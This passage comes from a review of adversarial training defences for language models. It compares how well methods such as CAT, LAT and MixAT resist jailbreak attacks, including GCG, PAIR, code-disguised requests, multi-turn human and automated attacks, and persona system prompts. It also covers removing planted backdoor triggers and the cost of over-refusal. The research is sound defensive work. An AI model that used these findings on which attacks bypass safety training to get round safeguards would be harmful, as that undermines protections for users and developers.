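The researchers then reworded the harmful requests politely, with no other attack. The R2D2 model, which had resisted GCG completely, complied with 12.5% of them. The CAT version of Mistral complied with 15%, down from 42.5% before training, while the CAT version of Zephyr complied with none. The CAPO version of Gemma complied with 10%, against 5% for the undefended model, a difference of two requests. Xhonneux and colleagues also noticed several harmful answers that the automatic judge had marked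 as safe, so the true rates are probably higher.

The more robust models also scored lower on tests of general ability. On MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of ten, Mistral's score fell from 6.74 to 5.81 and Zephyr's from 7.28 to 5.51. Both models lost 3.6 points on MMLU, a proportionally smaller drop.

### Giving more weight to the hardest examples

CAT averages its loss over all harmful requests, so the few that still break the model have little influence. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) keep the embedding attack but change the averaging. Their method, WARDEN, in effect weights each example in proportion to exp(L/τ), where L is its loss and τ controls how strongly training concentrates on the worst cases. If three examples have losses of 1, 1 and 3, and τ = 1, the last gets 79% of the weight instead of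 33%. In the more successful version, training recomputes τ at every step.

The tests used 40 HarmBench requests and four kinds of attack: the plain request, jailbreaks written by people, AutoDAN and GCG. On Mistral, adding WARDEN reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 10% to under 6% with CAT, and from 44.1% to 20.6% with CAPO. On Zephyr with CAPO, the average ASR fell from 22.6% to 12.1%, but this was not a real improvement, because the share of harmless requests answered also fell, from 97.5% to 47.5%.

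Zhang, Birrell and colleagues retrained CAT with its public code, and these baseline results matter as much as those for the new method. On Mistral and Zephyr, CAT again gave strong protection. AutoDAN's ASR fell from 95% to 2.5% on both models, and GCG's fell to 32.5% on Mistral and 22.5% on Zephyr. On Llama2, GCG succeeded on 32.5% of requests both before and after CAT, whereas Xhonneux and colleagues had measured a fall from 42.5% to 5%. On Llama3-8B, GCG succeeded on 10% of requests against the original model, 22.5% against the retrained CAT model and 2.5% against a publicly released CAT model. Small differences mean little with only 40 requests, but these are large enough to suggest that how well CAT works depends on details of the training run.

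Another response is to add text attacks to the training. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) combines them with embedding perturbations, on the grounds that perturbations alone miss some of the weaknesses that text attacks exploit.

### Perturbing hidden states

An attacker during training can also act deeper inside the model. In LAT, f stands for the layers before the perturbation and g for those after it, and the training objective is

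min_θ Σ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(g(f(x) + δ), y).

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) used this untargeted form, where the attacker makes the correct output less likely. The aim was to protect models against failures that developers hadn't foreseen. Because hidden states represent more abstract features than embeddings do, the team reasoned that slightly perturbing a hidden state might cause a failure whose trigger in the input would be very hard to find.

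The experiments compared latent adversarial training (LAT) with adversarial training on inputs (or on embeddings, for text) and with random latent perturbations. The models were first given trojans, which are hidden triggers that cause a chosen response, and then fine-tuned on clean data. On images, LAT's gain in the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under 18 unfamiliar attacks was 68% larger than that of standard adversarial training. The difference on text was small. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, tested on human-written adversarial passages, LAT's gain was only 1.1% larger than that of embedding perturbations.

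In Llama2-7B-chat, LAT removed the same trojans better than embedding perturbations when fine-tuning used one dataset and worse when it used another. Both methods made the trojans stronger in some runs. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) made LAT targeted, as CAT is. The attacker perturbs the hidden states of the request at four layers spread through the model to make a harmful answer likely and a refusal unlikely, and the model is trained to make the harmful answer unlikely and the refusal likely. They combined this with training on perturbed embeddings, so their best model was trained on both kinds of perturbation.

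The table shows ASR in percent, as judged by StrongREJECT, an automatic grader designed to avoid counting useless answers as successes. In prefilling, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. AutoPrompt is an older gradient-based search for tokens. The many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance and adds a GCG suffix.

| Model | Training | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot |
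|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | none | 17.7 | 27.7 | 8.2 | 16.8 | 20.8 |
| Llama2-7B | R2D2 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Llama2-7B | embedding perturbations | 3.0 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama3-8B | none | 8.9 | 48.8 | 15.1 | 19.7 | 16.5 |
| Llama3-8B | refusals, no perturbations | 14.3 | 13.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Llama3-8B | embedding and latent perturbations | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

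Embedding perturbations had a second, separate success on Llama2, where the retrained CAT had failed to stop GCG. Adding latent perturbations gave the best average on Llama2, but there was little left to improve, since no attack succeeded more than 4.3% of the time against embedding perturbations alone. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test embedding perturbations alone on Llama3, so we can't tell how much the latent ones contributed there.

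Refusal training without perturbations cut GCG's ASR on Llama3 from 19.7% to 3.9%, whereas the corresponding control on Gemma and Phi-3-Mini had almost no effect. The training data may explain the difference, since Sheshadri and colleagues generated varied requests and many different refusals, while Xhonneux and colleagues used a single stock refusal. But on Llama3, training without perturbations also raised PAIR's ASR from 8.9% to 14.3%, while training with them lowered it to 3.3%. On this model, perturbations seem to have mattered most against attacks that rewrite the request.

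Aiming at a specific harmful answer helped too. Untargeted LAT was about as good against several attacks but much worse against prefilling and GCG.

All these percentages depend heavily on the judge. With HarmBench's own judge, GCG's ASR on the undefended Llama3 was 59.6%, not 19.7%, and R2D2 and embedding perturbations did equally well against PAIR on Llama2, at about 18% each. After reading the answers themselves, Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that StrongREJECT also overcounted successful attacks, and that in some cases most of the "successes" were false positives. They also jailbroke their best Llama3 model by hand, using ordinary-sounding questions.

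LAT had clearer advantages outside jailbreaking. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models in which other researchers had planted a trigger for harmful answers, and tried to remove the trigger without knowing what it was. A separate model scored the answers for harmlessness. In one case, preference training raised the score in the presence of the trigger from −12.9 to −8.7, and adding LAT raised it to 2.7. LAT also made unwanted knowledge harder to recover after training had removed it. On tests of hazardous biology and cyber knowledge, retraining on two examples restored 75% of the lost performance when the removal had not used LAT, and 60% when it had.

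### Do the training attacks cover too little?

CAT and targeted LAT both push the model towards a harmful answer that the developer wrote in advance. Several newer methods try to expose the model to a wider range of attacks during training.

One approach is to train on more varied requests. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that very simple changes to a request, such as putting it in the past tense or translating it, still defeat adversarially trained models. They argue that the training requests cover too little of what people might plausibly type. Their method, DAT, generates many likely requests with a diffusion language model, which can produce a request and its answer together, and then applies continuous adversarial training to those requests.

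Another approach does not need a target answer. In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) compute the average difference between a model's hidden states for harmful and harmless requests, and keep the coordinates where this difference is most consistent. They subtract the result from the hidden states of harmful requests, which makes those requests look harmless to the later layers, and train the model to refuse them anyway. To limit over-refusal when the model is in use, a small classifier detects harmless requests that look harmful and shifts their hidden states back towards the harmless side.

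In October 2026, Chen, Wang and colleagues argued in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* that both kinds of latent attack are weak because they produce only one perturbation at each training step, which causes one kind of failure, usually plain compliance. Real jailbreaks also lead models to answer in character, in code or in another language. They argued that varying the requests doesn't solve this if training still pushes every request towards a fixed answer.

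Their method learns 64 vectors at once. It adds each vector v_k to the hidden states at an early layer and measures the resulting change at a deeper layer, averaged over several harmful requests. The average changes c₁, …, c₆₄ form the columns of a matrix C, and the attacker maximises its nuclear norm ‖C‖*, the sum of its singular values. This sum satisfies

‖C‖* ≤ ‖c₁‖ + … + ‖c₆₄‖,

with equality only when the columns are perpendicular. Two columns of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 2 if they are perpendicular but only about 1.41 if they are identical. The attacker therefore gains by making each change large and unlike the others. Since each column is an average, the change also has to be similar across requests. Training then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests under every one of the 64 vectors, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

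In one run, large, varied changes produced more harmful answers, even though this objective has no term for harm. The share of harmful outputs rose from 17% with random vectors to around 70% within a few steps, and the harmful answers became more varied in meaning. Some vectors led to role-play, some to code and some to other languages.

Chen and colleagues tested the trained models on seven attacks. The table shows average StrongREJECT scores, which measure how harmful and useful the answers are on a scale from 0 to 100, not how often attacks succeed. The mean covers all seven attacks. CodeChameleon disguises a request as a programming task. Over-refusal is the percentage of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests that the model refused.

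| Model | Training | Mean | GCG | TAP | CodeChameleon | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 29.4 | 49.9 | 34.3 | 23.3 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | targeted LAT | 10.2 | 6.9 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DAT | 8.7 | 4.0 | 12.7 | 19.4 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | target-free LAT | 4.1 | 1.3 | 11.6 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama3-8B | none | 15.7 | 29.8 | 21.2 | 22.3 | 10.0 |
| Llama3-8B | targeted LAT | 6.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 19.2 | 38.4 |
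| Llama3-8B | DAT | 6.3 | 3.3 | 7.7 | 19.0 | 27.4 |
| Llama3-8B | target-free LAT | 4.2 | 2.2 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 19.5 |
| Mistral-7B | none | 50.8 | 63.3 | 65.5 | 25.9 | 1.2 |
| Mistral-7B | targeted LAT | 12.7 | 9.7 | 19.3 | 22.8 | 4.7 |
| Mistral-7B | DAT | 10.9 | 7.9 | 14.1 | 21.4 | 3.3 |
| Mistral-7B | target-free LAT | 5.3 | 3.2 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 4.2 |

The CodeChameleon results fit the diagnosis best. Targeted LAT and DAT barely reduced CodeChameleon's score on any model, although both did well against GCG. Target-free LAT cut the score by well over half, as one would expect if some of its vectors had exposed the model to harmful answers in code. Target-free LAT made much less difference against TAP, the extension of PAIR. TAP was still the most successful of the seven attacks on Qwen and Mistral.

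Chen and colleagues took 1,000 training requests from OR-Bench, the benchmark also used to measure over-refusal, though they kept the test requests separate. The over-refusal figures could therefore favor their method over any baseline that had no such examples.

Chen and colleagues also repeated the no-attack control on Qwen. Fine-tuning on the same refusals without perturbations gave the lowest training loss but left the model much more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Targeted LAT with one vector did better, and the 64 most dissimilar vectors from a set of 512 did as well as all 512. They conclude that variety matters more than number. To establish that, they would also need to test 64 similar vectors, because targeted LAT differs from their method in both the number and the variety of vectors.

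*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) keeps the targeted attack but trains on statements from a personality questionnaire instead of harmful requests. The perturbation pushes the model to agree with an undesirable statement, and training teaches it to keep disagreeing.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that all of these latent attacks, including their own, add a vector to a hidden state and so explore only straight-line directions around it. They expect real jailbreaks to move hidden states in more complicated ways that no set of fixed vectors fully covers.

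## Does that protection hold against a wider range of attacks and against people?

After CAT, AutoDAN never succeeded against Mistral, but PAIR still succeeded on most requests, and an attacker can try both. Separate success rates for each attack don't show how often at least one of them would succeed. *MixAT* tested each model with seven attacks and counted a request as broken if any of them obtained a harmful answer. The share of broken requests is called the at-least-one attack success rate (at-least-one ASR).

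### Seven attacks on the same 40 requests

The requests came from the HarmBench test set, excluding those that ask for copyrighted text, which small models often can't reproduce. The researchers sent each request unaltered, then tried PAP, TAP, PAIR, AutoDAN, GCG and a set of human-written jailbreak prompts. The table shows the results for Zephyr-7B in percent. "Paraphrases only" means training on requests that PAP had rewritten, with no perturbation.

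| Training | Unaltered | PAP | TAP | PAIR | AutoDAN | GCG | Human-written | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 87.5 | 85 | 97.5 | 90 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| R2D2 | 7.5 | 65 | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 45 | 77.5 |
| CAT | 2.5 | 40 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 70 |
| Paraphrases only | 17.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 2.5 | 55 | 57.5 | 77.5 |
| MixAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 5 | 15 |

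CAT and paraphrase training protected against different attacks. CAT stopped nearly all GCG attacks and human-written prompts, but PAP, TAP and PAIR, which all reword the request, each succeeded about 40% of the time. Paraphrase training stopped most of the rewording attacks, but GCG and the human-written prompts succeeded on more than half of the requests.

Averaged over the seven attacks, CAT's ASR is only 20%. The at-least-one ASR is far higher because the attacks break different requests. If each attack succeeded independently of the others, the expected figure would be

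1 − 0.975 × 0.6 × 0.575 × 0.575 × 0.975 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 83%.

The measured 70% is a little lower, so the attacks overlap somewhat. An at-least-one ASR can only rise as testers add attacks, and a false alarm by the automatic judge on any one attack can raise it too, so these rates are not comparable across different sets of attacks.

The researchers ran the same seven attacks on three other models. The next table gives only the at-least-one ASR, in percent. Where two LAT models exist, it shows both.

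| Training | Zephyr-7B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| CAT | 70 | 82.5 | 92.5 | 82.5 |
| LAT | 52.5 and 97.5 | 40 and 67.5 | 75 | not tested |
| Paraphrases only | 77.5 | 70 | 85 | 100 |
| MixAT | 15 | 25 | 15 | 7.5 |

(The text of the paper gives 12.5% for MixAT on Zephyr, not 15%.)

On Llama3 and Qwen2.5-14B, CAT reduced the number of requests on which at least one attack succeeded by only three out of 40. It still worked against GCG, the attack it had the best record against, whose success rate on Llama3 fell from 47.5% to 7.5%. But PAIR succeeded on 67.5% of requests before CAT and 70% after.

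The LAT results are harder to interpret. No LAT version of Zephyr was public, so the researchers trained two with the official code. The better one, at 52.5%, was hardly usable. It scored 22.9% on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25%, and answered fewer than half of a set of simple harmless requests. On Llama3, the 40% is for a publicly released LAT model and the 67.5% is for a retrained one. The researchers could not reproduce the released model's robustness with the released code. The previous section described similar differences in retrained CAT models.

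CAT held against two further attacks. BEAST, a fast search for adversarial text, succeeded on 87.5% of requests to undefended Zephyr and on none after CAT. An attack that places examples of compliance before the request succeeded 94% of the time on undefended Llama3, 8% of the time after MixAT, and never after CAT or LAT.

### Perturbing paraphrases instead of the original requests

CAT centres its ball of perturbations on the original request x, whereas MixAT centres it on a paraphrase x′. If R(x) is the set of paraphrases of x, the attacker during training searches

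T_MixAT(x) = all x′ + δ with x′ in R(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Each paraphrase uses one of PAP's 40 strategies, picked at random. The gradient search and the losses are the same as in CAT. Each training batch starts from paraphrases with probability α, normally 0.5, and from the original requests otherwise.

With α = 1, MixAT trains on the same kind of paraphrases as the paraphrase-only method, and the only difference is that it perturbs them. On Zephyr, the perturbations reduced the at-least-one ASR from 77.5% to 12.5% and GCG's success rate from 55% to 2.5%. With α = 0, MixAT is equivalent to CAT with MixAT's shorter training schedule, and the at-least-one ASR was 75%. So the benefit requires both paraphrases and perturbations, and the schedule doesn't explain it.

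How paraphrases and perturbations are combined also matters. In a variant called DualAT, each batch contains either unperturbed paraphrases or perturbed original requests, never perturbed paraphrases. On Zephyr, MixAT had a lower at-least-one ASR than DualAT at eight of the nine values of α tested between 0.1 and 0.9. The perturbations also have to be updated as the model trains. When the researchers computed all of them in advance on the untrained model, the at-least-one ASR rose to 25% on Zephyr and 55% on Llama3.

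Training Zephyr cost an estimated $11 with MixAT, $20 with CAT, which takes more steps, and $192 with R2D2. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of MixAT's training examples closed most of the remaining gap, leaving an at-least-one ASR of 7.5% on Zephyr and 5% on Qwen2.5-14B, but raised the cost of training Zephyr to about $80.

MixAT did much worse on Mistral-7B. Its at-least-one ASR there was 52.5%, compared with 95% for CAT, and GCG alone still succeeded on 40% of requests.

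Some of MixAT's robustness may also come from refusing too much. XSTest contains 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous. On Llama3, the undefended model answered 98% of them, the released LAT model 63.6%, the CAT model 48.4% and the MixAT model 40%. On Qwen2.5-14B, MixAT also answered about 40%, and its score for general conversation fell from 85 to 62 out of 100. On Zephyr, though, over-refusal can't be the main explanation. The version trained with α = 1 answered 93.6% of the XSTest requests, nearly as many as the undefended model, yet its at-least-one ASR was only 12.5%.

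### Two tests of PAIR with opposite results

Xhonneux and colleagues concluded that CAT protects Zephyr against PAIR much better than R2D2 does. *MixAT* reports that R2D2 protects better on HarmBench requests, while CAT protects better on harmful requests from XSTest. The table gives PAIR's success rate in percent.

| Test | CAT | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Xhonneux and colleagues, 40 HarmBench requests | 10 | 40 (text) or 60 (table) |
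| *MixAT*, 40 HarmBench requests | 42.5 | 7.5 |
| *MixAT*, 40 harmful XSTest requests | 0 | 87.5 |

The choice of HarmBench requests is unlikely to be the cause of the difference. Xhonneux and colleagues took the first 40 in the test set, and the MixAT researchers took the first 40 that don't involve copyright, so the two sets overlap and may be identical. Forty requests are also enough to detect a difference of this size, since 4 successes in 40 give a 95% interval of about 4% to 23%, and 17 give about 29% to 58%.

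PAIR's results are much less predictable because its attacking model writes new prompts each time. In three runs against the same CAT model, it succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of the same 40 requests. The 10% reported by Xhonneux and colleagues lies within that range, so the two CAT figures are compatible. A test on 240 requests gave 20.8%, close to the average of the three runs.

In *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of jailbreak attacks and defences, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this inconsistency for 13 attacks. They used each attack to generate ten prompts for each of 12 harmful questions. For nine of the questions, some of PAIR's prompts worked and others didn't. Only ReNeLLM was less consistent.

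There are no repeated runs for R2D2, and the change from 7.5% to 87.5% between two sets of requests suggests that wording matters a great deal. R2D2 refuses partly on style, so PAIR might fail when its prompts keep the style of HarmBench's commands and succeed when they depart from it. R2D2 is also sensitive to the chat template, so a small difference in how the two teams formatted their prompts could have changed its result much more than CAT's, but neither team tested this.

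Other differences in set-up would probably not reverse the order. A better attacking model, more attempts, or running the models at full numerical precision should raise both figures. The MixAT researchers normally compressed model weights to 4-bit form, which made CAT look more robust than it was. When they trained and tested a CAT model without compression, PAIR's success rose from 55% to 75% and the at-least-one ASR from 67.5% to 90%.

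MixAT's advantage over CAT on Zephyr is large enough to hold despite all this variation. On 40 requests, the attacks succeeded on 28 (70%) for CAT, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 82%, and on 6 (15%) for MixAT, with an interval of about 7% to 29%. Those intervals don't include the randomness of the attacks, but repeated runs with five of the attacks gave at-least-one ASRs of 70%, 40% and 55% for CAT and 12.5%, 17.5% and 15% for MixAT. On 240 requests, without GCG and the human-written prompts, the ASR was 56.2% for CAT and 6.7% for MixAT. CAT's vulnerability is still uncertain by tens of percentage points.

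### Experienced people in a multi-turn chat

The human-written prompts in these tests were fixed texts that nobody could adapt to the model's answers. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired people who could adapt their prompts as the conversation went on. The team worked mainly at Scale AI, a company that tests models for their developers. Most of the red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) had tested at least three leading language models before release.

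They attacked four defended versions of Llama3-8B:

- LAT, in the targeted form that Sheshadri and colleagues developed.
- RR, which alters the model's hidden states when harmful content comes up, so that the answer turns into gibberish.
- DeRTa, which trains the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer.
- Cygnet, a closed model from the company Gray Swan AI that cuts off harmful answers in a similar way to RR.

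A red teamer had 30 minutes to elicit each of 240 HarmBench behaviours through an ordinary chat window, with no access to the model's internals and no way to write the start of its answer. If the attempt succeeded only in part, a second person started from scratch. A reviewer then checked each success, and if the reviewer rejected it, a third person made one more attempt. Finally, GPT-4o also had to classify the answer as harmful for the attempt to count.

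The researchers also ran six automated attacks, each limited to a single turn. The table gives ASR in percent. In the combined row, a behaviour counts as broken if any of the six attacks succeeded.

| Attack | LAT | RR | DeRTa | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, multi-turn | 75.4 | 51.7 | 87.9 | 70.4 |
| Six automated attacks combined | 10.0 | 8.3 | 68.3 | – |
| PAIR | 5.8 | 5.4 | 29.6 | – |
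| GCG | 2.9 | 2.9 | 35.0 | – |

Cygnet's developers had reported a 0% success rate for the automated attacks, but Li and colleagues could not run those attacks on a closed model. On the three open defences, people's success rate exceeded that of the combined automated attacks by between 19.6 points (DeRTa) and 65.4 points (LAT). Automated tests were therefore most misleading about LAT, the defence trained on latent perturbations. LAT did almost as well as RR in those tests, yet people broke nearly 50% more behaviours on LAT than on RR.

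The human figure for LAT is probably conservative, because GPT-4o rejected about 11% of the LAT jailbreaks that human reviewers had approved. Without that filter, the ASR would have been about 85%. The automated figure is also strict, because a person had to confirm every success. That may partly explain why *MixAT* reports 40% for the released LAT version of Llama3, while Li and colleagues report only 10%. The attacks also differed, and Li and colleagues used neither PAP nor the human-written prompts that succeeded on a quarter of the requests in the MixAT test.

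Li and colleagues warn against reading their results as a "one-to-one comparison" of human and automated attacks. The human attackers could take several turns and choose among three levels of randomness in the model's answers, and they were limited by time rather than number of messages. The automated attacks had one turn and a limit on computation, though some of them could use the model's internals. Human testing also costs orders of magnitude more, so a comparison at equal cost might look different. Almost 92% of the successful conversations took more than one turn, but the study didn't test the same people with a single turn, so its results can't separate human skill from the benefit of a longer conversation.

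It also lacks a human test of the original Llama3-8B. The 75.4% therefore shows that people can usually break a LAT model, but not how much harder LAT made the model to break. Successful attacks on LAT took 17.3 minutes on average, the longest of the four, but the red teamers disagreed about how hard it was to break. Several called it harder than most models they had tested, while one found it only marginally harder than the normal Llama3 and used the same tactics on both. Others noticed that LAT cut off its answers partway and rarely recovered after a first refusal, sometimes rejecting harmless questions from then on. Reversal games that had worked well on Cygnet mostly failed on LAT, while fictional settings and innocent-sounding questions often succeeded.

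### Multi-turn attacks by software

More recent tests suggest that the number of turns explains much of the gap. One of the 13 attacks that Xu and colleagues used, ActorBreaker, is an automated multi-turn attack. They didn't test CAT or LAT, but one of their five defences, CircuitBreaker, is the method that Li and colleagues call RR. Like LAT, it works on hidden states, though it doesn't train on perturbed ones.

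Their measure for defences is the relative reduction in ASR,

ν = (α − α_d) / α,

where α is the ASR without the defence and α_d the ASR with it. (This α has nothing to do with MixAT's mixing ratio.) On Llama3-8B, CircuitBreaker reduced PAIR's success by 76% and PAP's by 96%, but ActorBreaker's by only 24%. ActorBreaker had succeeded on about 68% of requests against the undefended model, so roughly half would still succeed. The red teamers at Scale AI had broken the same defence on 51.7% of behaviours. Software that can hold a conversation thus seems to do about as well against this defence as experienced people, although the two studies used different requests and judges.

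CircuitBreaker was also weak on Llama3 against CodeAttacker, which disguises the request as a programming task. The defence reduced that attack's success by only 29%. Targeted LAT was similarly weak against CodeChameleon, another attack that uses code. A defence's results can also vary by model. On Mistral, CircuitBreaker reduced CodeAttacker's success by 80% and ActorBreaker's by 63%, but PAIR's by only 47%.

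Multi-turn attacks were also hard for other kinds of defence to stop. The most effective of the five was a classifier that reads the model's hidden states and blocks suspicious prompts before the model answers. It stopped most attacks entirely, but reduced ActorBreaker's success by only 32% on Mistral and 46% on Llama3.

The same pattern appears in models without added defences. Xu and colleagues tested ten such models, released between 2023 and 2025. One of the strongest single-turn attacks, which optimises a suffix using the model's token probabilities, succeeded on 97% of requests against Llama3-8B and on none against OpenAI's o1-mini. ActorBreaker succeeded on 68% against Llama3-8B and 53% against o1-mini. Better safety training had almost eliminated the threat from the single-turn attack but made much less difference to ActorBreaker.

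If a defence is trained on perturbations of single requests, no perturbation budget covers additional conversation turns. Protection against a long conversation would therefore have to come from what the model learned about harmful requests in general.

### The same attack under a different system prompt

Robustness can change with the system prompt, the instructions an operator places before a conversation, even when the model, requests and attack stay the same. Li and colleagues used a single one-line system prompt for every defence. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of changing only the system prompt.

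They generated attack prompts for seven open models and 50 harmful requests with PAIR, AutoDAN and LAA, which uses the model's token probabilities. They optimised all the prompts with the model in its default setting, then reused them unchanged under five system prompts, each describing a personality trait such as openness or conscientiousness. None of these descriptions mentioned safety.

On Llama2-7B, LAA succeeded on 1 of 50 requests (2%) in the default setting and on 29 (58%) when the system prompt described a conscientious character. Harmful requests without an attack failed in every setting, so the personas were not jailbreaks on their own. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one persona gave a higher ASR than the default. That count somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the highest of five noisy persona results will often exceed the default by chance, but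 the rise for LAA on Llama2-7B is far too large to be chance.

Some personas instead made attacks less successful. AutoDAN's success rate on Llama3.1-8B fell from 54% to as low as 2%. Decreases are weaker evidence than increases because Park and colleagues had optimised the attack prompts for the default setting. A decrease may only mean that the attack prompts are poorly suited to the new system prompt, and an attacker who optimised them again for it might regain most of the lost success.

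No trait was safe or unsafe in general. On Llama2-7B, the conscientious persona raised LAA's success rate by 56 points and PAIR's by 4, but didn't change AutoDAN's. Ordinary job descriptions also had large effects. Park and colleagues tried 15 role prompts from a public collection on Llama2-13B, where LAA succeeded 14% of the time by default. The philosophy tutor prompt raised this to 64%, while the performance engineer prompt lowered it to 4%.

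All seven were ordinary chat models that had not been trained on perturbed embeddings or hidden states, so the size of the effect on a CAT or LAT model is unknown. The study does give some reason to think latent training could be relevant. Park and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the hidden state just before the answer to predict whether an attack would succeed. They then averaged the hidden states for each system prompt and measured how far each average lay along the classifier's direction. This distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the ASR across the default setting and the five personas.

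If a classifier predicts individual outcomes well, its average predictions will almost automatically follow the success rate, so that correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. The 15 role prompts are a better test because the classifier had not seen them during training, and for them the correlation was 0.61. An ordinary system prompt therefore seems to act partly like a shared shift in the hidden states, which is the kind of change some versions of LAT train against. But the correlation doesn't show that the shift causes the attack to succeed.

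## Why should robustness to perturbed embeddings carry over to text?

The simplest explanation would be coverage. Suppose every adversarial version of a request x produced embeddings inside the region that training perturbs, so that T_text(x) ⊆ T_embedding(x). Then

max over T_text(x) of L ≤ max over T_embedding(x) of L,

because the worst case in a set is at least as bad as the worst case in any part of it. A model with a low loss throughout the ball would resist every adversarial prompt, including those that nobody has written yet.

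This argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that training makes the loss low everywhere in the ball, but CAT takes only ten gradient steps, which find a point with high loss, though not necessarily the highest. The second is that adversarial prompts lie inside the ball, which is very unlikely given measurements of real models.

### How far apart real tokens lie

Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, developed a defence that trains a model to represent a disguised harmful request like a plain one that it would refuse. To judge how finely an attacker could adjust embeddings, they sampled differences between token embeddings in Gemma 2 9B. The first percentile of the differences in a single coordinate was 0.025. Each embedding has 3,584 coordinates, so two tokens are typically at least 0.025 × √3,584 ≈ 1.5 apart. This calculation follows the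 paper's appendix, which treats 0.025 as a difference in one coordinate, whereas the main text calls it a distance between embeddings. Comparing the distance of 1.5 with CAT's ε would require expressing it as a fraction of the average length of Gemma's embeddings, which isn't available here.

Successful embedding attacks moved the embeddings much less. When Easley and Farquhar put no limits on the attacker, the perturbed embeddings were almost the same length as the originals, and their cosine similarity to the originals was very close to 1. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For vectors of equal length, a similarity of 0.995 corresponds to a perturbation of 10% of that length, the largest ε that Xhonneux and colleagues describe as typical. A cap on the perturbation's length would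 therefore hardly have restricted the attacker. Easley and Farquhar instead made the attack ignore very small gradient values. Without this restriction, it almost always succeeded against every defence they tested.

Embedding attacks thus find failures very close to the original request, where there is probably no other text, as in the toy vocabulary. A larger ball would include some word swaps, but still no prompts with added tokens.

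### Requests missing from the training set

A larger ball also can't make up for kinds of request that are missing from training. Hu and colleagues separate two sources of error in adversarial training. The first is failing to find the worst perturbation of a given request. The second is training on too few kinds of request. If ℓ(x, y) is the worst-case loss near request x for harmful answer y, the developer wants a low value of

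R_pop = average of ℓ(x, y) over all the requests people might make,

but can only compute

R_emp = average of ℓ(x, y) over the training set.

A better search for perturbations improves ℓ at the requests in the training set, but does little for past-tense or translated versions that are far from all of them. Hu and colleagues still considered new requests necessary, even though they trained both their own method (DAT) and the CAT baseline with no limit on ε, so that only the number of search steps restricted the perturbation.

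Their theorem describes when generated requests can fill the gap. Let R_gen be the same average over requests from a generator, let M be the largest possible size of ℓ, and let η be the average total variation distance between real and generated requests for the same harmful answer. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any set of requests. Then

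|R_pop − R_gen| ≤ 2Mη.

If M = 10 and η = 0.05, the two averages differ by at most 1. But nobody can measure η directly, because the true distribution of harmful requests is unknown. The training loss also has no fixed limit to use as M, because it contains logarithms of probabilities. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 candidates for each of 100 harmful behaviours and kept the 16 that drew the most harmful answers. This is a sensible way to choose training data, but the theorem covers the generator's full output, not a selection from it.

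The generated prompts were at least varied. Their average cosine similarity to one another was 0.178, lower than for prompts from GCG or from an attack that makes random changes to the text. Variety makes it more likely that a new prompt resembles something the model saw in training, but the model still has to generalise from that to the new prompt.

### A theorem about linear transformers

Fu and Wang gave the first theoretical account of how training on embeddings could protect against attacks on the input itself. They replaced the chat model with a much simpler one that does in-context learning, meaning it works out a task from examples in the prompt without changing its parameters.

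Each prompt contains N solved examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N) and a query x_q. The inputs are vectors of length d₀ drawn from a normal distribution with covariance Λ. The answers are y = wᵀx, with a new hidden weight vector w drawn for each prompt. The model has to infer the rule from the examples and predict y_q.

The model is a single attention layer without the usual nonlinear step (softmax). Fu and Wang placed an embedding matrix W in front of it, which turns each input x into a vector Wx of length d. This allowed them to define two different attacks:

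- During training, the attacker adds a vector of length at most ε to the embedding Wxᵢ of every example.
- During testing, the attacker adds a vector of length at most ρ to each of the last M inputs xᵢ, before the embedding step. This stands in for an adversarial suffix.

The theorem limits the test error, which is half the average squared difference between the prediction and y_q under the worst attack:

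error ≤ C · (1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + C′.

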